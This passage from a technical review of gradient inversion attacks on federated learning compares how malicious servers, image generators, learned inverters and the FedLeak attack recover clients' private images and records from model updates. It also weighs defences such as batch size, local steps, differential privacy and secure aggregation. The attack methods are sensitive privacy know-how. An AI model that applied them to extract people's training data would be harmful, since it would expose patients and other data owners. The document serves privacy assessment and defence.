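The usual reply is that clients can detect such changes, as Carletti and colleagues argue in *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2026). Guo and colleagues consider attacks by malicious servers impractical for the same reason and advise clients to verify the architecture and parameters of every model they receive. They cite Garov, Dimitrov and colleagues (2024) for this, but that paper is about disguising such attacks.

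Shi and colleagues argue that the server can more easily hide its changes to the model in the first rounds, since initial weights can have any pattern. Zhang, Shi and colleagues likewise assume that a client cannot reliably tell a crafted model from a normal one. Neither study tested a detector, and their argument seems weak for the attacks they describe. Every weight in Shi and colleagues' crafted layer has the same value, which ordinary random initialisation would never produce.

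A client first has to compare the architecture, including layer widths and any activation function parameters, with the one agreed. It should then look for linear layers whose weight matrix has rank 1, meaning that the rows are all identical or proportional. Checking only for identical rows is not enough, because a server could multiply each row and its bias by a different positive number and compensate in the next layer without changing how the bins work. Convolutional filters with a single nonzero weight and layers with no active neurons are also warning signs.

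A client can check for fishing by running the received model on its own data to see whether the loss for one class has suddenly jumped, or by computing the gradient of each example separately to see whether one makes up nearly the whole sum. Attacks that send different models to different clients fail if the clients use a channel the server does not control to compare cryptographic fingerprints of the models they received. For the first round, the clients can agree on a public random seed and generate the initial weights themselves.

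Good accuracy doesn't show that the server is honest. In a test by Shi and colleagues, the model reached a final accuracy of 73.0% without an attack and 73.5% after an attack in the first round. None of these checks helps if the server's operator also supplies the client software and can leave them out.

### Plausible pictures from random noise

Attackers with a pretrained image generator do not need to change the model. In GGL, the version that Guo and colleagues tested, the attacker infers the label, gives it to the generator and adjusts a short list of other inputs until the generated image's gradient is close to the client's. The generator was trained on ImageNet. On ImageNet pictures, it produced realistic images of the right kind, and batch size, training stage and local steps did not seem to affect them.

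Guo and colleagues then replaced the client's gradient with random noise and kept only the label. The attack still produced plausible images of the class, so the earlier results were evidently convincing mostly because of the generator and the label. On CIFAR-100, which differs from the generator's training data, the images did not resemble the right kind of object.

If a client's photograph shows a particular dog on a beach and the attack returns a different dog of the same breed on a lawn, the server has learned the breed but not which dog the client photographed or where. The breed may be private, but the server could have read it from the label without a generator. Counting the returned picture as a reconstruction would attribute to the gradient what the attacker already knew.

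A fair test therefore runs the same attack with the real gradient and with noise, and counts only the improvement over noise. Another test is whether the result resembles the private photograph more than it resembles other pictures of the same class. With 50 candidates, guessing finds the right one 2% of the time, so only a higher rate indicates that details of the image have leaked. If the candidates come from many classes, an attack can score well just by getting the label right.

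The control does not show that generators are harmless. Guo and colleagues compared these images by eye, so they could have missed a small contribution from the gradient. Other attacks clearly use the gradient. For example, the attack by Badiya and colleagues became far more accurate once it also had the gradients of the added positional embeddings. CI-Net starts from an untrained generator, which has no prior knowledge of classes.

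Shi and colleagues' decoder is also a learned prior, but it receives features taken from the update. They trained one decoder on 500 pictures of monarch butterflies. From batches of 64, it recovered 92% of pictures of another kind of butterfly and 65% of pictures of frogs. An attacker's data therefore need not match the client's closely, although the attack works less well when the match is poor.

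### Learned inverters and transformers

Learning to Invert (LTI), by Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023), reconstructs images with a trained network instead of a search. The server has the model, so it can compute the gradient of any image it owns. It does this for a collection of images and trains the network to turn each gradient back into its image. When a client's update arrives, one pass through the network gives the reconstruction.

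The method needs images similar to the client's. The same image has a different gradient after every round, so a server may have to retrain the inverter for each model it attacks. The inverter can also be very large. A first layer of 1,000 neurons that took the full gradient of ResNet-18 as input would need about 11 billion weights. Guo and colleagues found that larger batches, higher resolution, repeated labels and more complex networks all worsened the results. They rate the quality of the reconstructed images as low even when the attacker's data are suitable.

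GradViT, by Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022), adapts gradient matching to vision transformers, where a search can recover the right patches in the wrong places. The LoRA attack by Guo and colleagues uses GradViT's penalty on mismatched patches. Zhang, Shi and colleagues list both GradViT and the attack by Geiping and colleagues as effective up to a batch size of 8. However, the attack by Geiping and colleagues recovered a few clear images from a batch of 100, so batches larger than 8 are not necessarily safe.

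### Which settings still matter

The table combines the comparison by Guo and colleagues with the results above. "Bins" covers Robbing the Fed, Scale-MIA and ARES, and "fixed generator" means a search like GGL.

| Setting | Gradient matching | Bins | Fishing | Fixed generator | Learned inverter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger batch | Helps the client | Helps only relative to the number of bins | No effect | No effect | Helps |
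| Higher resolution | Helps | No effect on an inserted layer; otherwise depends on the network | Helps | No effect | Helps |
| Activation function | Some effect, depending on the attack | Little effect; the server can adapt the weights | Probably as for a single image | Not tested | Not tested |
| More local steps | Helps against simple attacks | Little effect in the tests | Reportedly no effect | No effect | Helps |
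| Later training stage | Usually helps | No effect; the server sets the weights | Helps the attacker | No effect | Conflicting results |

"No effect" has opposite meanings in two of these columns. With bins, the server recovers the private images whatever the settings. The settings don't affect the fixed generator because it uses so little information from the gradient, and a client worried about that attack should protect its labels.

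## Judging the privacy of a whole training configuration

A server usually gives all its clients the same settings, but the clients hold different amounts of data and take part in different rounds. Some updates therefore leak far more than others, and a configuration's privacy should be judged by the most exposed update it allows.

### Working through a configuration

An assessment starts with what the server receives. This may be one gradient, the weight change after local training, or only the sum of several clients' updates. The server may also receive the running averages of the normalisation layers. In FedAvg, it needs the number of examples each client holds to weight the clients.

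Privacy also depends on who the attacker is. The five settings matter most against an honest-but-curious server. If the server might alter the model and clients can't independently check it, the settings offer little assurance, and the clients need a different kind of protection. Other participants could also be attackers, since they receive the shared model in every round.

The assessor then looks for the smallest batch and the fewest local steps that any client will actually have, which can differ from the values in the configuration file. The assessor also checks the first round in which a client with sensitive data takes part and how many rounds it joins, because the server can store every update.

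The assessor should choose an attack only after this, and it should be the strongest one that fits the model. For a model with a wide linear layer at the input, the assessor would use the exact attacks, and for a language model, tests of individual tokens. For a convolutional network, the assessor would use gradient matching and account for local steps by replaying them or using a surrogate model. The simulated attacker should know the labels and the client's settings, since a real server often does.

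The result should include the worst-recovered example as well as the average. The number of examples tested limits what a clean result can prove. If an attack recovers none of $n$ randomly chosen images, the share of recoverable images could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} .$$

This is about 3% for 100 images, or 300 people in a federation of 10,000 people with one image each. For a single image, it is 95%.

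### Two clients with the same settings

Suppose a server trains ResNet-18 on 224 × 224 images and tells every client to use a batch size of 32 and make two passes over its data. One client has 1,024 images and another has one. In each pass, a client takes one local step per batch, even if the batch is incomplete.

| | Client with 1,024 images | Client with one image |
|---|---|---|
| Images per batch | 32 | 1 |
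| Local steps | 64 | 2 |
| Unknown pixel values | 154 million | 150,528 |
| Update entries per pixel value | 0.08 | 78 |

The batch size of 32 does not protect the second client, which has only one image and so no others to mix it with. The second pass hides one intermediate set of weights but adds no new data. An attacker can replay both steps, and the bias changes in the last layer still reveal the label. The server can also identify this client as the one to attack, because it has each client's example count.

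An honest-but-curious server would probably partially recover the second client's image, as earlier attacks did with single images of this size. A malicious server could insert a linear layer and recover the image exactly.

The first client is much better protected against gradient matching. In a smaller case, with 192 images and 12 local steps, *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reached an average of only 13.55 dB, which a uniform grey picture could also score. But a malicious server that sorted the 1,024 images into 1,000 bins would still leave about 36% of them alone in a bin. Guo and colleagues note that a variant of the binning attack still works when clients take several local steps.

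A client with 1,025 images and a batch size of 32 has a less obvious problem, because the last batch of each pass contains only one image. The weight change sums the average gradient of each batch, so this image's gradient counts in full, while each image in a complete batch counts 1/32 as much. Clients can avoid this by dropping incomplete batches. The server can also require a minimum number of examples to take part, though this excludes small clinics and people with little data.

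### What a failed attack can mean

An attack can fail because the update does not contain enough information, or because the search did not find information that was there. The resulting picture looks like noise in both cases.

Fan and colleagues give an example of a failed search. They attacked single MNIST and CIFAR-10 images through a network with three fully connected hidden layers and got noisy images with a PSNR of about 10 to 11 dB. The gradients of these images were at a distance of 0.15 to 0.2 from the client's. When they added noise to the original images, the distance stayed below 0.1 even for noise of 16/255 per pixel value (a PSNR of 24 dB). These noisy copies matched the client's gradients better than the attack's results did, so the search had stopped too early. Restarting it and temporarily increasing the step size hardly helped.

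The failure does not show that the images were private. A server could have recovered them exactly by division if the network's first layer has biases, as such layers normally do.

Rounding can also make an attack fail. When Valadi, Beerens and colleagues attacked the object detector YOLOv8-nano, the distance between the gradients varied by only about $10^{-10}$ between noise and the true image. 32-bit numbers cannot represent such small differences near 1, so the attack returned a uniform picture. With 64-bit numbers, it recovered faint but visible structure.

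### Testing the path from noise to the image

The detector experiment comes from the 2026 version of *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, which also proposes a cheaper test that helps to interpret failures. The test uses the private image $x^*$, so it is a tool for assessors rather than attackers. It starts from random noise $x_0$ and moves in small steps along the straight line

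$$x(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,x_0 + \alpha\,x^* .$$

At each point $x_i$ it measures how much the next step $\delta_i$ towards the private image would reduce the gradient distance $D$. It then does the same for ten steps of equal length in random directions $u_k$:

$$\Delta_i^* = D(x_i) - D(x_i+\delta_i), \qquad \Delta_{k,i} = D(x_i) - D(x_i+\|\delta_i\|\,u_k).$$

The comparison with random directions is necessary because moving towards the private image also removes noise, which alone might reduce the distance, whatever the image shows. The random directions are smooth patterns because pixel-by-pixel noise would be too weak a baseline.

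The score $\nu$ is the share of steps at which at least one random direction does better than the true one, averaged over ten noise images and over the path up to $\alpha = 0.9$. The whole test takes about 4,000 forward and backward passes, while a single attack takes around 10,000 iterations, each requiring more computation than one of those passes.

If the true direction were no better than the random ones, it would rank first one time in eleven, and $\nu$ would be about 0.91. The scores for all three detectors in training mode are close to this value.

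| Model | Images and mode | $\nu$ | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | CIFAR-10, adapted early layers | 0.00 | Recovered the image |
| SwinV2-T | CIFAR-10, adapted early layers | 0.05 | Recovered the image |
| ConvNeXt-T | CIFAR-10, adapted early layers | 0.01 | Failed |
| ViT-B/16 | CIFAR-10, adapted early layers | 0.09 | Failed |
| MaxViT-T | CIFAR-10, adapted early layers | 0.76 | Failed |
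| YOLOv8-nano | Street and household scenes, inference mode | 0.00 | Recovered faint structure |
| YOLOv8-nano | The same, training mode | 0.97 | Failed |
| RetinaNet | The same, inference mode | 0.68 | Failed |
| RetinaNet | The same, training mode | 0.88 | Failed |
| DETR | The same, identical in both modes | 0.91 | Failed |

No model with a high score leaked a recognisable image, but ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16 resisted the attack despite low scores. To investigate these cases, Valadi and colleagues started the full attack from partly corrupted copies of the private image. Swin-T and SwinV2-T leaked the image from any starting point. With the other three models, a worse starting image gave a worse reconstruction. For MaxViT-T, LPIPS rose from 0.014 when the attack started from the true image to 0.131 when it started from noise.

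The test does not establish that the gradient lacks usable information, which is how Valadi and colleagues interpret both kinds of failure. In the one-weight model, where the private value is 2 and the gradient is $x^2$, the matching error increases along the path from −1 to 2 until the path reaches 0. A random step in the opposite direction reduces the error, so the test indicates a problem over the first third of the path. Yet the gradient determines the private value except for its sign. A high $\nu$ means that gradient matching is unlikely to succeed from that start, but another method might still recover the data.

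### Normalisation, early layers and a second image

On standard ImageNet versions of the five classifiers at 224 × 224 pixels, the attack partly recovered an image only from Swin-T. The client had sent the gradient of a single image, and the attacker knew the label. With two images in the batch, the reconstruction from Swin-T was almost entirely noise, and SSIM fell from 0.387 to 0.108.

A batch size of two is not safe in general, because Yin and colleagues recovered recognisable objects from the gradients of a different network at larger batch sizes.

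The way a network normalises its activations had a large effect on leakage. In training mode, changing one pixel shifts the batch statistics and so changes how a batch normalisation layer rescales all its inputs. In inference mode, the layer uses fixed running averages, so changing a pixel doesn't affect the rescaling. A standard ResNet-18 resisted the attack in training mode and leaked in inference mode, as YOLOv8-nano did. An assessor therefore has to test the mode that clients use.

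The position of the normalisation layer seemed to matter too. The pre-activation version of ResNet-18, which puts normalisation and ReLU before each convolution rather than after it, leaked recognisable content from batches of 16 CIFAR-10 images even in training mode. But this version also has no ReLU after the skip connection, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that removing this activation helps an attacker, so comparing it with the standard ResNet-18 cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

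Adapting a network to small images can also make it leak more training data through its gradients. ImageNet models usually downsample the image in their first layers, which would destroy most of a 32 × 32 image, so developers reduce the downsampling. For ConvNeXt-T, this change raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points. The standard SwinV2-T resisted the attack at 224 pixels, but a version with adapted early layers leaked almost fully on CIFAR-10. The image size also differed, so the early layers may not be the only reason.

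These results rest on little data because Valadi and colleagues used one target per setting. For ImageNet, they tried five images on Swin-T and kept the one that leaked most clearly, so the choice may reflect Swin-T's weaknesses more than those of the other models. The attack's failures on this vulnerable image are more meaningful than failures on a random image would be, but another image might have leaked from ConvNeXt-T.

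The verdicts also depend partly on visual inspection. ConvNeXt-T had an SSIM of 0.343, close to Swin-T's 0.387, but the researchers saw only weak traces of colour in its reconstruction. The path test does not help at 224 pixels, because its random directions are too weak there and $\nu$ is 0 for every model.

Valadi and colleagues exclude attacks that use learned priors. They also warn that common medical imaging setups, which have small networks, low resolution and pre-activation designs, resemble the ones that leaked.

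### The dispute over realistic settings

Du and colleagues call gradient inversion "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible". Guo and colleagues write that users who follow their advice don't need to worry about current attacks, and Valadi and colleagues consider image reconstruction improbable in modern configurations. Fan and colleagues disagree. They reviewed applications and software libraries for federated learning, found that these commonly use batches of 16 to 64 and either one local step or one local pass, and reported reconstructions under those conditions.

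Their attack, FedLeak, changes the search used in gradient matching. In each iteration, it compares only the largest half of the dummy gradient's entries, by magnitude, with the client's gradient. It also blends the slope at the current dummy image with the slope at a nearby image, which is meant to make the search more stable. The objective adds the smoothness term and a penalty on large activations.

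On CIFAR-10 batches of 32, comparing half the entries gave 21.33 dB, and comparing all entries gave 15.06 dB. The benefit of blending is unclear because the published results for different blends repeat the first five values from the test of how many entries to compare.

The hardest test used microscope images of lung and colon tissue, scaled to 224 × 224 pixels, and a ResNet-10 pretrained on ImageNet. The attacker had no normalisation statistics and inferred the labels. With batches of 16, PSNR fell from 18.40 dB after one local step to 16.74 dB after two, 15.57 dB after four and 13.55 dB after twelve. Three volunteers compared the twelve-step reconstructions with the originals and judged that 20.4% strongly overlapped in content. The share was 0.35% for ROGS, an older attack that the researchers gave more information.

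| Study | Client's data and training | Attack | What counts as recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Batches up to 100; up to ten local steps; mostly ResNet-18 with random weights | Existing gradient matching, with and without a generator | LPIPS below 0.1 |
| Guo and colleagues | Batches up to 64; up to five passes; mostly ResNet-18 | One gradient-matching attack from 2020, plus generators and malicious servers | Image scores, without a fixed limit |
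| Valadi and colleagues | Mostly one image and one step; modern classifiers and detectors | Gradient matching with estimated or exact normalisation statistics | SSIM and visual inspection |
| Fan and colleagues | Batches of 16 to 64; up to 12 steps; mostly pretrained ResNet-10 | FedLeak | Image scores and three volunteers |

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as recovery. In the twelve-step test, FedLeak had an average LPIPS of 0.345, which Du and colleagues would call a failure, yet the volunteers recognised the content of one image in five. Tissue samples of the same type look alike, so some of these matches may not identify a particular patient. Fan and colleagues also compared each original with the most similar reconstruction in the set, which raises the scores. But ROGS had almost no successes under the same procedure, so the procedure can't explain all of FedLeak's result.

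The learning rate also matters. Clients in this test used 0.0001, and Xu and colleagues found that local weights hardly move at that rate. The twelve steps therefore probably protected the client mainly by increasing the number of images from 16 to 192. Fan and colleagues also attribute the decline mainly to the larger effective batch. A client with a higher learning rate might be harder to attack with FedLeak, which does not replay the local steps.

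FedLeak's results also conflict with some of the advice based on older attacks. Guo and colleagues recommend more complicated networks, but with batches of 32, FedLeak did better on ResNet-34 (18.92 dB) than on ResNet-10 (17.73 dB). Clients whose images all shared one label were slightly more exposed (18.82 dB) than clients with five classes (17.73 dB). After the first few rounds, the stage of training made little difference.

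The view that gradients leak private data only under narrow conditions therefore holds for the attacks and networks its proponents tested. It is weakest where they base general advice on those attacks' failures, because an attack with a better search recovered more from the same kind of update.

### What the settings cost

Each setting has its own cost in accuracy, computing or communication.

| Change | Accuracy | Memory and computing | Communication |
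|---|---|---|---|
| Larger batch | Fewer weight changes per pass, so training may need more passes | Memory grows with the batch | Same per round; possibly more rounds |
| Higher resolution | Depends on whether the task needs the detail | About four times as much when the sides double | Same for most convolutional networks |
| Different activation | Often small; only 0.2 points between ReLU and GELU in one test | Little change | None |
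| More local steps | Can fall, especially when clients' data differ | More computing per round | Usually fewer rounds |
| Joining later | Early training lacks this client's data | None | Fewer updates from this client |

Memory limits the batch size because the device has to store every layer's output for every image until it has computed the gradient. A client can avoid this limit by processing a few images at a time, adding up their gradients and updating the weights only at the end. This gives the same average gradient as a large batch, except in networks with batch normalisation.

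Local steps save the most communication. A ResNet-18 update takes about 47 megabytes at 32 bits per number. The client with 1,024 images sends one update after its 64 steps, whereas sending a gradient after each step would take about 3 gigabytes.

The drawback of many local steps is drift, which means that clients with different data pull their models in different directions. Suppose two clients train a single weight $w$, one with the loss $\tfrac12 w^2$ and the other with $\tfrac92(w-1)^2$. The sum of the losses is smallest at $w = 0.9$. If each client trains to its own minimum, they return 0 and 1, which the server averages to 0.5. More rounds do not help, because the clients return the same weights each time. With one small step per round, the shared weight would approach 0.9.

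Fan and colleagues measured about 90% accuracy with one local step and 85% with twelve. They attribute the drop to overfitting on small local datasets. They had divided the tissue images randomly among the clients, so the clients' data were similar. Accuracy could drop more if the clients' data were very different.

Clients can also drop the smallest gradient entries before they send an update. When Wei and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, dropping half of the entries cut the attack's success rate from 100% to zero, while accuracy stayed at about 86 to 87%. On LFW, the attack still always succeeded when clients dropped 80%, and failed only at 90%. The defence is even weaker against FedLeak, which Fan and colleagues found could reconstruct data about as well from the largest 20% of entries as from the full gradient.

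Quantisation rounds each entry to one of a few possible values, and results for it conflict. Du and colleagues stopped the attacks on CIFAR-100 with 2-bit values and lost no more than 5% accuracy. Scheliga and colleagues report that Zhu and colleagues needed 8-bit values to stop their attack and lost 22.6%. In the one-step test by Fan and colleagues, quantisation lowered PSNR below 10 dB but left the model with 10% accuracy on five classes, which is worse than guessing if the classes are equally common. The methods and tasks differ, so a client has to measure the loss of accuracy on its own model.

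Noise is another option, but Scheliga and colleagues report that accuracy fell by up to 9.8% when Wei and colleagues added enough to prevent leakage.

### Differential privacy and secure aggregation

None of these settings puts a limit on what a future attack could recover. Differential privacy does. A randomised procedure $M$ satisfies it if, for any two datasets $A$ and $A'$ that differ in one example and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

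$$\Pr[M(A) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(A') \in S] + \delta .$$

A client can do this by clipping each example's gradient to a fixed maximum length, summing the clipped gradients, and adding random noise in proportion to that maximum.

The limit applies to reconstruction because an attack can only process what $M$ outputs. Suppose an attacker knows that the private image is one of 1,000 equally likely candidates. Without an update that used the image, the attacker has a 0.1% chance of guessing it. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a negligible $\delta$, seeing the update raises that chance to at most 0.27%, whatever the attack or prior. With $\varepsilon = 5$ the limit is 15%, and with $\varepsilon = 10$ it exceeds 100%, so it provides no guarantee. Chuan Guo and colleagues (2022) and Hayes and colleagues (2023) derive bounds specifically for reconstruction.

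The guarantee depends on how differential privacy is applied. If the server adds the noise after receiving the updates, it has already seen them without noise. If one patient contributed ten images, the effective $\varepsilon$ for that patient can be ten times as large. Each further update also weakens the guarantee, and Scheliga and colleagues note that it weakens with more passes and more shared parameters.

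Strong privacy guarantees can make a model useless. Fan and colleagues cite a ResNet-18 that reached only about 10% accuracy on ImageNet at $\varepsilon = 71$. They also tested noise combined with another defence on tissue images. FedLeak recovered some content at $\varepsilon = 1{,}000$ but none at $\varepsilon = 100$, even though the formula above gives no guarantee at either value.

Secure aggregation sets no such limit, and against gradient matching it works much like a larger batch. With 12 local steps and batches of 16, FedLeak became much weaker when the server saw only the sum of two clients' updates, and it failed with three clients, who had 576 images in total. Malicious servers and exact attacks on wide linear layers can still get around secure aggregation.

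In the test by Fan and colleagues, the cryptography also added 702 seconds per client and 794 seconds on the server to each round, while local training took 2.6 seconds. Combining secure aggregation with noise can reduce the loss of accuracy, because each client needs to add only part of the noise that protects the sum.

### A decision about hospital data in Sweden

Two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning in a pilot project to predict which patients with heart failure would return to hospital. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection (IMY) reviewed the project. According to Valadi and colleagues, IMY concluded in its 2023 report that the local model weights might contain sensitive information, and that an attack, though not trivial, could allow one participant to reconstruct private information from the other. The project ended without an extension.

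The pilot used tables of patient data, so the disputed results on images are little help in judging it. Tabular data can also leak: Wei and colleagues reconstructed every record they attacked in a breast cancer dataset with 32 attributes, using a network with one hidden layer. But each of those updates came from a single record, which exposes the data far more than an update from many steps on thousands of patients. Judging the pilot would require knowing the type of model, the smallest number of patients behind any update and the number of local steps.

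Valadi and colleagues see the pilot as a case where uncertainty about the attacks stopped a useful project. They add that Swedish policy has since become more favourable to federated learning, as long as organisations assess the specific risks.

Having only two providers was a separate weakness, because secure aggregation would not have kept their updates secret from each other. Each could subtract its own contribution from the combined model to obtain the other's. A third provider would prevent this unless two of the three worked together.
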